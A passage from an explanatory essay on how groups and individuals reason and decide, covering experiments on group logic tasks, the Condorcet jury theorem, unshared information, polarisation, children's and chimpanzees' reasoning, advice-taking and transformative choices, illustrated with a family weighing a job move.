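| Valid, believable | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Invalid, believable | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The groups did better overall on both subjects, but by much less than on the four-card task. They had already seen the same arguments, so some of the gain might have come from a second try. An experiment by Massolo and colleagues avoids this problem because some students worked alone and others worked in groups. The groups averaged 6.07 correct answers out of 8 and the individuals 5.70, a difference of about five percentage points.

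On factual subjects, the groups improved only at recognising valid arguments. One invalid argument concluded that some writers are not famous women from the premises that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if every writer were a famous woman who didn't act. In the table, the groups' lower score on invalid arguments like this could be due to chance. But in the experiment with separate students, groups did clearly worse, judging about 50% of such arguments correctly, compared with 61% for individuals.

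Massolo and Traversi suggest that when everyone in a group believes the conclusion, more people look for ways to support it and nobody looks for a counterexample. They think the groups discussing abortion did better on such arguments because their members disagreed about the conclusions. That is hard to reconcile with the make-up of the groups, since 92% of the students supported abortion rights and about two thirds of the groups contained no opponent. The last row of invalid arguments is also puzzling, because the groups were worse than individuals at rejecting bad arguments for conclusions that most of them opposed, and myside bias should have made those the easiest to reject.

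Massolo and Traversi conclude that "truth wins" best described the groups' decisions about factual arguments, while majorities decided those about abortion. They suspect that students who discussed abortion were trying to win others over to their opinion instead of explaining the logic. This is plausible, but the contrast between the two subjects is weaker than it looks. Both rules fit cases in which most members were right to begin with, so only cases in which one member was right can distinguish them. In those cases, the group usually got the answer wrong on both subjects. It was right 27% of the time on factual arguments and in 7 of 17 cases on abortion.

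One reason may be that these were yes-or-no questions, which people can get right by guessing. Someone who guessed correctly has no argument to offer. Trouche and colleagues avoided this problem by counting an answer as right only if the person could explain it.

### Voting without discussion

If groups often end up following the majority, they might save time by voting. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that this can work surprisingly well. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 0.6 chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent of one another. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

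0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If five people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time, and this approaches 100% as the group grows. This result is the *Condorcet jury theorem*. The theorem also implies that larger groups do worse when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority in a group of three is right 35% of the time, and in a group of five, 32%.

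The theorem provides a benchmark for judging discussion. *Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) compared majority voting with and without discussion. In the experiment, 250 students in Pittsburgh judged whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true. They voted in groups of five, and if they were paid for that part, each member earned a dollar whenever the majority was right. Some groups voted without communicating, while others could first exchange messages for up to three minutes. The researchers classed a statement as easy if more than 60% of students had leaned toward the correct answer beforehand, and hard if fewer than 40% had.

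| Statements | Single votes right, silent | Majorities right, silent | Single votes right, after chat | Majorities right, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Medium | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Hard | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Discussion made groups more accurate on the hard statements but less accurate on the easy ones, even though it made individual votes slightly more accurate on the easy ones too. Burdea and Woon suggest that discussion may have spread doubt and pushed groups towards guessing. A simpler explanation is that votes were no longer independent after discussion. Five independent votes that are each right 77% of the time produce a correct majority 92% of the time, which is the rate the silent groups achieved. If five people always vote the same way, their majority is right only as often as any one of them. About two thirds of the groups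 that talked voted unanimously, compared with less than a fifth of the silent ones.

Discussion improved people's opinions but removed most of the effect of counting separate opinions. On easy statements, counting them separately helped a lot, and losing that benefit outweighed the improvement. On hard statements, a silent vote magnified the errors that most people shared, so groups gained both from better opinions and from avoiding most of that magnification.

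People can't easily tell when a question is one that most of them get wrong, because it can still feel easy to all of them. Across all statements, majorities were right 53% of the time without discussion and 60% after it, but these averages depend on how many hard statements the researchers included. Accuracy varied even more between individual statements. After discussion, every group correctly rejected the claim that Rome hosted the 1896 Olympics, but every group also rejected a senator's claim that 90% of Americans wanted stronger background checks for gun sales, which fact-checkers had rated true.

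The quality of the discussions also varied. One consisted entirely of four students each writing that they thought the statement was true, when it was false. Readers could learn from such messages how others would vote, but had nothing to check. The students wrote longer messages about harder statements and offered more facts and arguments, which may partly explain why discussion helped most with those statements.

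People can combine discussion with independence. In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment in which a live audience of 5,180 people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then by agreeing on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. People in each group could correct each other's worst mistakes, but a mistake that one group talked itself into didn't spread to the others. The woman could do something similar by asking two sets of friends who don't know each other.

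### Facts that nobody mentions

Family members may have all the information they need between them and still not share it. In *You All Need to Hear This*, Bauer and Haret (2026) analyse a model in which each person supports the option favoured by more of the facts they know. People speak only if they disagree with the current majority, and then reveal every fact that supports their side.

Suppose there are nine relevant facts about the woman's job offer, each equally important. Five favour staying and four favour moving, so the family should stay. Each of the three knows three facts, and no two of them know the same one:

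- The partner knows two facts in favour of staying and one in favour of moving.
- So does the teenager.
- The woman knows one in favour of staying and two in favour of moving.

The family begins two to one in favour of staying, which is the correct choice. The woman disagrees, so she tells the others her two facts in favour of moving. The partner and the teenager now each know two facts for staying and three for moving, and they change their minds. Since everyone agrees, nobody has a reason to say more. The family moves, although its members between them knew all five facts in favour of staying.

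Bauer and Haret then work out what happens in very large groups whose members start with a random selection of the facts. Suppose there are 100 facts, and 60 favour the better option. If each person starts with 39 of the 100, the majority begins by supporting the better option. The minority then reveals all 40 facts that favour the worse option. Nobody knows as many as 40 facts for the better option, so everyone ends up supporting the worse one.

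If each person starts with 51 facts, a few people happen to know more than 40 in favour of the better option and keep supporting it. They are now the dissenters, so they reveal all 60 facts on their side and win everyone back. With 71 facts each, the majority never changes its mind. Bauer and Haret think the first case may be the most realistic, since people seldom investigate so thoroughly before they form an opinion. In some of their simulations, groups did better when facts favouring the better option were harder to find, because its supporters then began as a minority and had a reason to speak.

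Real people can reject a weak argument, and they often explain themselves even when they agree, so real discussions needn't go this badly. But experiments have found a similar problem. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of students choose between imaginary candidates for student president. When everyone read all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided it so that each student saw only a few of that candidate's strengths, most groups chose someone else, although they could have identified the best candidate by pooling what they knew. Groups tend to spend their time discussing facts that everyone already knows.

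If all three family members had said what they knew on both sides before anyone gave an opinion, they would have counted five facts against four.

### Growing surer together

Discussion can also make people more extreme, an effect psychologists call *group polarisation*. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs into separate groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Most of the liberal groups became more liberal, and most of the conservative groups became more conservative.

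Becoming more confident after a discussion isn't always a mistake. Suppose the woman, her partner and a friend start with no opinion on whether the new firm is in trouble, and each then finds evidence that makes them 70% sure that it is, which is odds of 7 to 3. If their evidence is independent, they should multiply their odds when they compare notes, which gives about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. But if all three read the same newspaper article, they should still be only 70% sure. People may not notice that they share a source, especially when each describes it in their own words.

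People may also agree aloud with something they don't believe. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after several actors had confidently given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, but far less often if even one actor gave the right answer. The actors gave no reasons, so the experiment shows the effect of hearing other people's verdicts, which outnumber arguments in many family discussions.

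Even people who share only accurate information can settle on a preference that has no basis. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, had 2,000 people play managers in a hiring game. In each game, ten managers chose from ten types of candidate, distinguished only by colour, over 50 rounds. Managers earned bonuses for successful hires. Some saw only their own results, and others saw everyone's.

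When one colour was best, managers who saw everyone's results earned 17% more. When all colours were equally good, sharing results didn't increase earnings, but the managers still converged on a few colours. In more than 78% of trials, a single colour received over half of the final hires. Everybody was drawn to a colour that happened to do well early on, and the others couldn't catch up. Simulated managers who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule also converged, so careless reasoning wasn't the cause.

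This resembles the two doctors who share results and give up on the better treatment, except that the managers' mistake harmed the candidates rather than the managers. A group can therefore make the best possible decisions by its own measure and still treat people unfairly, and its members would have no reason to notice.

### Choices with no answer to demonstrate

Whether groups do better depends heavily on the task. Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) describe tasks by 24 features in *The Task Space* so that researchers can compare results from different experiments. They had 1,231 people do 20 tasks, either alone or in groups of three or six. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), teams did anywhere from three times worse than the strongest individual to 60% better. An average over such different tasks would be a poor guide to any particular one.

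The psychologist Patrick Laughlin arranged tasks on a scale by how conclusively people can demonstrate the right answer. *Intellective* tasks, such as the four-card task, are at one end, where a person who is right can prove it. *Judgmental* tasks, such as deciding which of two paintings is more beautiful, are at the other. The less demonstrable the answer, the more members a group tends to need on one side before it adopts that side's view. One member may be enough for an intellective task, while a judgmental task usually takes about two thirds of the group.

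For truth to win, a member who is right must also have the ability, motivation and time to show the others why. The four-card task makes this easy, because anyone can imagine turning over the 7 and finding a vowel. The woman has no similar way to prove that her career matters more than her partner's choir. If they disagree about this, the success of groups at puzzles is no reason to expect the better view to prevail. The Condorcet theorem doesn't help either, since it assumes that there is a right answer and that each voter has some chance of finding it.

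But a large choice usually contains smaller questions that do have answers, such as whether the new school teaches the same syllabus. If only the teenager has read both syllabuses, they can show their parents the pages, and being outnumbered makes no difference. Discussing these questions separately gives a lone member who is right the best chance of being heard, though a family that decides each one by majority may face the discursive dilemma.

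Pooling information has benefits even when no answer can be proved correct. The partner's remark about the exams was useful even though nobody could calculate how much weight it deserved. The dangers of group discussion also remain, and some are probably worse. In the four-card task, anyone who sees the answer can correct the rest of the group, but a judgmental task may offer no such chance, so a fact that nobody mentions in the first conversation may never come up. It would help the family to write down their opinions before they talk, because afterwards they won't be able to tell how much they already agreed.

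Confidence is also likely to count for more. Trouche and colleagues showed that arguments can overcome it, but they deliberately chose problems where arguments would be at their strongest. They note that for questions of perception and general knowledge, researchers can reproduce a group's conclusion by adding up its members' opinions, weighted by confidence. The woman may have thought about the job offer for weeks before raising it at home, so she will probably sound surer than anyone else. Her confidence may be a reason to trust what she says about the job, but not about how happy her partner would be in the new city.

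## Whether thinking alone is an argument with oneself

The woman had been thinking about the job for weeks before she raised it at home. Two people could agree about every experiment on groups and still disagree about what she was doing during that time. An individualist will say she was reasoning in the ordinary way, and her family later gave her more to reason about. Others will say she was holding a conversation in her head, raising objections to the move and answering them.

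Mercier and Sperber's view is less flattering. Given myside bias, she was probably rehearsing her own case rather than arguing with herself, since an argument requires an opponent who wants that case to fail.

If thinking alone is arguing with oneself, children should argue with other people before they can weigh reasons alone, and animals that don't argue shouldn't weigh reasons at all. Adults should also reason better alone when they imagine an opponent. This last prediction is the weakest test, because an individualist can also expect an imagined opponent to help by reminding people to look for what they have missed.

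### Piaget and Vygotsky

Piaget, who called logical reasoning an argument with oneself, thought that children learn it mainly from other children, because a child who disagrees with an adult can give way. Children whose peers contradict them have to give reasons, and in time they learn to ask themselves for reasons before anyone else does.

A few years later, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky claimed more broadly that every higher mental ability appears twice, first between people and then within the child. Small children often talk aloud to themselves while doing something difficult. Piaget thought this speech failed to allow for a listener and would fade as children became more sociable, whereas Vygotsky thought it was social speech turning into silent thought. He also emphasised help from adults and more capable children, who guide a child through a task until the child can do it alone.

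### Children who give each other reasons

*The early ontogeny of reason-giving* (Köymen and Tomasello, 2020) reviews experiments in which pairs of young children had to decide something together. In one of these, *Reasoning during joint decision-making by preschool peers* (Köymen, Rosenbaum and Tomasello, 2014), 24 pairs of 3- and 5-year-olds set up a toy zoo. To place a polar bear, a child might just point out that there was some ice, leaving the partner to work out why that mattered. Zoos don't usually have pianos, so the children gave fuller reasons for where to put one, such as that the musician was playing for visitors who were resting.

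Köymen, Mammen and Tomasello (2016), in *Preschoolers use common ground in their justificatory reasoning with peers*, taught children of the same ages unusual facts about an invented animal, such as that it eats rocks. Each pair then had to decide what the animal needed. Children who had learned the facts together typically just said "Rocks". Those who had learned them separately, and didn't know their partner knew them too, more often explained what the animal eats. Even 3-year-olds fitted their reasons to what the listener already accepted, as people must when they try to persuade someone.

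Objecting to someone else's reason seems to come later. In another experiment, a girl has to walk to school in the rain, and two children must choose the box with the thing she needs. One child knows that the umbrella is broken, which is a good reason to reject it, and that the rain boots have polka dots, which is no reason to reject them. Five-year-olds used the relevant fact but not the irrelevant one to object to their partner's suggestion, and 3-year-olds didn't show this pattern. By 7, children often compared their evidence openly. When one child had heard from an uncertain girl that the animal ate sand, and the other had heard from the animal itself that it ate rocks, the first agreed to choose rocks.

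These results fit internalisation but don't establish the order it predicts, because the experiments didn't test whether the same children could weigh reasons alone. Three-year-olds can draw conclusions alone. In one task, they saw that a toy animal with inky feet had left tracks to one of two houses. When an adult asked how they knew where another toy with clean feet was, they often pointed to the tracks, so they had worked out that it must be in the other house. Köymen and Tomasello accept that infants make inferences by themselves, and suggest only that private deliberation may come from conversation, which they call speculation.

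The evidence that arguing improves children's reasoning is stronger. When 3-year-olds practised solving problems in conversations that included counterarguments, they later produced more counterarguments than children without this practice. The later problems were new, so the children weren't just repeating what they had heard. With older children, the benefit extended to work they did alone. *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity* (Zavala and Kuhn, 2017) describes a programme in which middle-school pupils debated over several years. They went on to write better essays than pupils who had spent as much time on whole-class discussion and essay writing. In a similar programme, the phrase "Others might say" appeared more and more often in pupils' essays. This suggests that the pupils had learned to expect an opponent, which is more specific than the general improvement an individualist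 could attribute to practice.

Köymen and Tomasello call the process Vygotskian, but one of their findings fits Piaget's theory better. When 4- and 6-year-olds discussed moral dilemmas, they contradicted their partner and justified their views more often when the partner was another child than when it was their mother.

It also matters what kind of argument children internalise. In an experiment with 5- and 7-year-olds, some pairs competed to convince each other and others won a reward together for good decisions. The cooperating pairs gave more arguments and more often addressed their partner's reasons as well as their own. Tomasello takes this as evidence that people learned to reason to decide well together, rather than to win. But if children internalise this even-handed kind of discussion, it is hard to see why adults reasoning alone are so one-sided.

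The habit of exchanging reasons doesn't seem to be specific to one culture. In *Children across diverse societies exchange reasons to resolve disagreements*, Schleihauf, Langenhoff and colleagues gave pairs of children aged 5 to 9 a joint decision to make. The 360 children, from China, Kenya and the United States, gave each other reasons without prompting.

### Weighing evidence without argument

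Chimpanzees seem to weigh evidence, even though they don't argue. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested this at a sanctuary in Uganda, in five experiments with 15 to 23 chimpanzees each. An experimenter hid food in a box, gave a chimpanzee a clue and let it choose a box, then gave a clue that favoured a different box and let it choose again. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing it rattle was a weak one. Chimpanzees that started with the weak clue changed their minds much more often than those that started with the strong one. According to Nautilus, they made the rational choice two or three times as often as the other choice.

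404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes the remaining experiments. In one, the experimenter gave a strong clue for one box and a weak clue for another, then took the first box away. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue over an empty one, so they had remembered a clue they hadn't needed until then. In another, the experimenter either shook a box a second time or dropped a second piece of food into it. The new information changed their minds more often than the repeated clue. The woman makes the same distinction when her teenager repeats a story she has already heard from her partner and she gives the repetition no weight.

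The last experiment surprised the researchers most. A conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), gives the details.

The chimpanzees first chose a box because it rattled. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. The chimpanzees were much more likely to switch boxes after seeing the stone. A version with pictures gave the same result. Chimpanzees that had seen food through blurry glass were more likely to switch when the screen turned out to have a picture of an apple on it.

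Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent evidence explicitly and reflect on it. An interactionist will probably reply that this is inference, not reasoning, because a chimpanzee can keep track of how likely each box is to hold food without thinking of the rattle as a reason. If a box is nine times as likely to rattle when it holds food, a rattle turns even odds into 9 to 1. But a box with a stone in it would have rattled anyway, so once the stone comes out, the odds return to even, and a weak clue for the other box makes that box the better choice. An animal that knows which things rattle could do this without thinking about reasons.

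Philosophers disagree about whether that is a fair description. Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó argue that an animal must be evaluating its evidence if it gives up a belief on learning that the evidence was unreliable. Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, are sympathetic but think existing experiments can't show this. In one, dogs stopped following a person's pointing after it led them to empty containers, but still followed a new person's. They may have judged the first person unreliable, or just come to associate that person with disappointment. Niederl and Virányi think a similar objection arguably applies to the chimpanzees, because the new evidence made the old evidence irrelevant instead of only casting doubt on it. The leaf rules out the simplest explanation, that chimpanzees give up on a box when something inedible comes out of it, but not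 the explanation based on odds.

The interactionist's reply is therefore reasonable, but it narrows the theory. When the woman learns that the recruiter earns a commission, she gives less weight to the recruiter's claims about the firm. If a chimpanzee can do something similar by inference alone, she may be able to as well, and much of her careful thinking on the walk wouldn't need a capacity that evolved for argument. Interactionists also can't count every animal's success as mere inference and then cite animals' failures as support for their theory.

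Apes and children differ most clearly in how they respond to disagreement. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) showed apes and children two boxes with a reward in each and let them choose the reward that looked bigger. The experimenter then turned the boxes to show a second view, where lenses sometimes made the other reward look bigger. Before choosing again, participants could look into the boxes from above. Apes and 5-year-olds checked more often when the two views conflicted, but 3-year-olds didn't. In a second experiment, the conflict came from a partner, who chose the box the participant believed was empty. This time the 3-year-olds checked more often too, but the apes seemed to ignore the disagreement.

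Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing the order that internalisation predicts, since the children doubted themselves because of another person before they did so because of conflicting views of an object. But the two tasks differed in other ways, and 3-year-olds may have found the lenses confusing. The apes also managed the solitary check without any history of argument, so argument can't be the only way to acquire it. Apes don't always ignore others, either. In a newer experiment, 22 chimpanzees changed their minds more often when a competitor had evidence and they had none than when it was the other way round, although the difference was only just statistically significant.

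### Writing both parts

Zavala and Kuhn tested whether an imagined argument helps adults. They gave 60 undergraduates a list of a city's problems and the promises of two candidates for mayor. Half wrote a dialogue between two television commentators who disagreed about the candidates, and the other half wrote an essay on the candidates' merits. Everyone then wrote a short television speech for the candidate they preferred.

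In these speeches, 60% of the essay writers made at least one claim with no support, compared with 20% of the dialogue writers. The dialogue writers mentioned an average of 2.07 city problems and 3.53 proposed actions, compared with 1.23 and 2.27 for the essay writers. Zavala and Kuhn also report that the odds of criticising a candidate were about 40 times higher in the dialogue group. That figure exaggerates the difference, because it compares criticisms with unsupported claims, and the dialogue writers made very few unsupported claims.

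The speeches show how much people had taken in, not whether they chose the better candidate. The instructions also differed, since only the dialogue writers had to produce the best-argued debate they could. Zavala's doctoral dissertation, which describes the same writing tasks, is less positive than the article. It reports that the benefit largely didn't carry over to the speech. Writing the dialogue seems to have made people compare the candidates more, but it is less certain that they kept doing so afterwards.

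A later experiment tested whether hearing two people argue has an effect beyond that of hearing their views separately. Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024), in *Enriching Thinking Through Discourse*, showed 70 adults in an American city a video about illegal immigration. Half saw two actors argue, and half saw the same actors present nearly identical ideas separately. All the participants favoured letting people who had arrived illegally as children stay, and after the video they explained why. The table compares them with people who saw no video.

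| | No video | Separate statements | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 98 | 138 | 186 |
| Discussed both staying and leaving | 25% | 29% | 46% |
| Commented on the issue as a whole | 33% | 26% | 54% |

The ideas were almost the same in both videos, so the exchange itself probably made the difference. Some people who saw no video first answered a series of questions about how far their own view extended, and only 4% of them went on to discuss both options. The groups were small, but this suggests that going over one's own position isn't enough to bring the other side to mind.

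Even a large benefit from a second voice wouldn't show that reasoning evolved for argument. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that discussions between chatbots appear to have some of the benefits of human discussion, and chatbots have no evolutionary history of arguing.

### A second guess

A person can also treat their own second opinion as if it were someone else's. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. The gain was about a tenth of that from averaging with another person's guess, or about a third when the second guess came three weeks later. According to McGraw Hill's teaching material, a preregistered replication in 2014 also found the average more accurate than either guess.

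Averaging two guesses helps when their errors differ. Suppose the woman guesses that rent in the new city will be 1,400 a month, and later guesses 1,700. If the true figure is 1,600, her guesses are off by 200 and 100, but their average is off by only 50. If two guesses are equally accurate and *r* is the correlation between their errors, averaging multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + *r*)/2. Averaging would therefore reduce this error by 30% if *r* were 0.4 for guesses from two different people, but by only 5% if *r* were 0.9 for two guesses from the same person.

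Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tried to make people's second guesses differ more from their first. People guessed the dates of historical events, and some then followed directions that Boing Boing (2009) reproduces. They had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, consider what those reasons implied, and guess again. Averaging their two guesses gave them about half the gain of averaging with a second person, whereas guessing again without the directions did little.

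Although these directions sound like an argument with oneself, the reasons may have helped only by moving the second guess away from the first. Waiting three weeks before guessing again also helps, even though people don't spend that time debating the questions with themselves. In *Reducing the Sampling Dependency Between Visual Numerosity Estimates Improves Aggregated Estimation Accuracy*, Azarov, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit when people estimated how many things they could see, a task that hardly involves reasons. The benefit of a second guess is therefore better evidence for aggregation within one mind than for argument within it. Azarov and colleagues add that the gain is generally larger when the estimates come from different people.

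### A friend's problem

The woman could also ask herself what she would tell a friend who had received the same offer. In three experiments with 693 people, published in 2014, Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross found that people reasoned more wisely about a friend's relationship problems than about their own. They defined wise reasoning as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives, looking for compromise and allowing for change. The difference disappeared when people thought about their own problem as an outsider would.

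This technique involves another person's viewpoint but no exchange of arguments, so an individualist can easily explain it by saying that people think better about a problem when they are less caught up in it. Studies of it also measure how people reason, not how well their decisions turn out. If the woman imagined advising a friend, she might be quicker to admit that she doesn't know how her partner would feel about leaving the choir, but she would still have to ask to find out.

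## Who should take part in a substantial choice

Many people prefer to make decisions without asking anyone. Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, gave 3,517 adults in 12 countries up to six everyday dilemmas. In one, José can afford either an orchard or a herd for his family, and in another, Marcos can help a neighbour prepare a field before the rains, but his own harvest will suffer. Participants said which of four strategies they would use: follow a gut feeling, reason it through by themselves, follow friends' advice, or post the question anonymously and follow the most common answer from strangers.

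In the first stage, between 37% and 60% of each sample chose to reason alone and between 23% and 40% chose intuition. Only 9% to 22% chose friends' advice, and 2% to 12% chose the crowd. In two Indigenous communities in the Amazon, most people also preferred to rely on themselves. People who defined themselves more by their relationships chose advice somewhat more often, but advice wasn't the majority choice in any sample.

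People expected their compatriots to behave differently, asking friends about as often as they would use intuition or reason alone. Even among those who expected others to seek advice, about 70% preferred to decide by themselves.

These are stated preferences about invented people, and Grossmann and colleagues caution that only field studies can show whether they govern real decisions. In the first stage, someone who chose friends' advice had to follow it even if it went against their own reasoning. Nobody could choose to talk it over with friends and then make up their own mind, which is probably what most people mean by asking for advice. A later stage dropped the clause about ignoring other sources, but choosing friends' advice still meant basing the decision on it, and people again preferred to rely on themselves. They may have wanted to keep the final say more than they wanted to think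 alone.

People chose advice in 24% of dilemmas between two attractive options, such as José's, but in only 8.5% of dilemmas between their own interests and someone else's. A likely reason is that Marcos can't ask whether to help his neighbour without revealing that he is thinking of refusing. The woman's job offer involves both kinds of dilemma. She can easily ask a friend which firm is better, but may not want to ask whether her career is worth her child's last two years at school.

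### What it costs to discount advice

Psychologists usually measure how people use advice by asking for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and letting them revise their own. The *weight of advice* is how far they move:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the woman thinks the move will cost 10,000, and a friend who has made a similar move says 14,000. If she revises her figure to 11,200, she has given the advice a weight of 1,200/4,000 = 0.3. If the friend's estimate is as accurate as hers and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5. Giving advice less than the best weight is called *advice discounting*.

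*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight people gave to advice was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The meta-analysis found no sign that people from more individualistic countries discounted advice more.

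Discounting advice a little sacrifices almost no accuracy when the adviser is no better than the person asking. If the woman gives equally accurate advice a weight of *w*, her mean squared error is [(1 − *w*)² + *w*²] times her error without advice. A weight of 0.5 halves the error, and a weight of 0.37 reduces it to 0.53 times its original value, which gives her about 93% of the possible benefit.

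Underweighting advice loses more accuracy when the adviser is better. If the friend's typical error is half the size of hers, the best weight for the friend's estimate is 0.8, which reduces her mean squared error to 20% of its original value. A weight of 0.48 reduces it only to 33%.

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two experiments. People judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, then saw the judgement and confidence of a computer adviser. In the first experiment, advice raised accuracy from 42% to 51% on average, although people gave it a weight of only 0.36. The best adviser raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, but people could have gained another 6 just by copying that adviser, or another 12 by combining the two judgements as well as possible. In the second experiment, people still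 discounted good advice even though they were told how accurate they and the adviser were. They also gave too much weight to advisers who were generally confident, whether or not those advisers were accurate.

Asking more people doesn't solve the problem, because people give their advisers about the same total weight however many there are (Yaniv, 2012). The average estimate of four independent friends, each as accurate as the woman, is as good as the expert's estimate. If she gives that average a weight of 0.37, her mean squared error falls only to 0.43 of what it was, when it could have fallen to 0.20 with the best weight.

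Yaniv also tested a remedy. People estimated the calories in a food after seeing other people's estimates, but one group wasn't told what the food was, so its members couldn't form their own opinions. This group was more accurate than the people who knew the food, because its members had no opinion to protect.

The average weight people give to advice may hide worse losses in accuracy. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that people often ignore advice completely, sometimes adopt it completely, and only occasionally compromise. If a person's own estimate and the adviser's are equally accurate on average, switching from one to the other gains nothing unless the person can tell which is better in a given case. An average weight of 0.37 could therefore come from people who get most of the benefit of advice or from people who get none of it.

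Interactionists have a reason to expect discounting, since the advice in these studies is usually a bare number and listeners should be wary of a claim that comes without reasons. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* adds that most of these opinions aren't strictly advice, since nobody gave them in order to help. People also know why they made their own estimate but not why the adviser made theirs. This difference can't fully explain discounting, because people discount advice even on unfamiliar questions, where they have few reasons of their own. But it suggests the woman should ask her friend how the 14,000 breaks down, because she may find that she forgot the deposit on a new flat.

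### Choices that change the chooser

The move has a definite cost, which an adviser can estimate more or less accurately. But how much the woman will value life in the new city may depend on how living there changes her.

A note in *Big Decisions* describes someone who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring too, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. Old Person didn't want the preferences that New Person was glad to have. She asks who could say whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf.

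In her earlier essay, Ullmann-Margalit argued that such a change is more than a revised estimate. If the woman learns that rents are rising, she can work out how this affects her other beliefs about the move. But a person who opts may afterwards notice different things and count different things as evidence, and can't predict this from their current beliefs. Ullmann-Margalit thought the idea of an optimal choice might not apply to people who opt, but she didn't conclude that they must be irrational, and left open whether they could still choose reasonably.

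L. A. Paul developed the problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they couldn't have learned in any other way. Someone who has never tasted durian can't know what it tastes like or how much they would enjoy it. Other experiences also change what a person cares about, and having a first child typically does both. People usually choose by imagining each future and judging how good it would be to live it. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't do this, because they don't know what it will be like and will judge it by values they don't yet have. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes Paul as adding that the decision can still be rational, but not if people base it on imagining what having their child would be like.

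An obvious reply is that someone deciding whether to have a first child can ask parents. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Paul Bloom and others argue that people's reports of an experience can be enough for a rational decision. A person has a first child only once, but millions of people have done it. Similarly, if 80 out of 100 families like the woman's were glad they had moved, she could put her own chance of being glad at about 0.8 without imagining what the move would be like.

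Paul answers that other people can't tell you what it will be like to be *you* afterwards. This is true, but their experience can still be useful. The woman doesn't know whether she would be one of the 80 or one of the 20, and a probability of 0.8 expresses that uncertainty. If she knows that she makes friends slowly, she can look for families who also made friends slowly.

Paul's better point is that the people who answer may be judging by tastes the choice gave them. In one of her examples, everyone who has become a vampire says that it is wonderful, but they all judge it with a vampire's tastes. Parents who say they are glad to have had children may likewise be speaking as New Persons. Their answers are good evidence that the woman would be satisfied, but not that she should now aim at that kind of satisfaction. Paul suggests that people can choose partly on whether they want to discover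 who they would become.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes instead that a person should weigh the values of their past, present and future selves. A post on the Oxford University Press blog shows why the present self shouldn't always decide alone. Suppose someone who loves Disney World can buy a year's pass that becomes valid only when they are 80. If they consider only their present values, they will pay a high price for something they probably won't want by then. But a person who considers only their future values could choose a life that now repels them, just because they would come to like it.

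Suppose the woman now values moving at 50 and staying at 60. She expects that after a few years in the new city she would value life there at 80, and that if she stayed she would still value staying at 60. If her present and future selves count equally, moving scores (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × 80) = 65 and staying scores 60, so she should move. If her present self gets more than two thirds of the weight, she should stay.

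A past self can change the result too. Perhaps she once promised herself never to live far from her parents. Suppose that past self would have rated moving at 30 and staying at 60. If that self gets a fifth of the weight and the other two selves share the rest equally, moving scores 6 + 20 + 32 = 58, and she should stay.

The arithmetic doesn't determine how much each self should count. It also assumes that 80 means the same to her future self as it would to her now, which is as hard to establish as whether her 60 means the same as her partner's. Her individual decision therefore resembles a family's, but is harder because she can't consult some of the members. People who have already made a similar move are the closest substitute she has for her future self.

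How much of this applies to the job offer depends on how far the move would change her. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves* cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new society. A move within one country would probably have a smaller effect, and she can learn more about a city by visiting than about having a child by babysitting. The teenager may change more than she does, since a new school at that age can bring new friends, tastes and ambitions.

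### How assisted choices turn out

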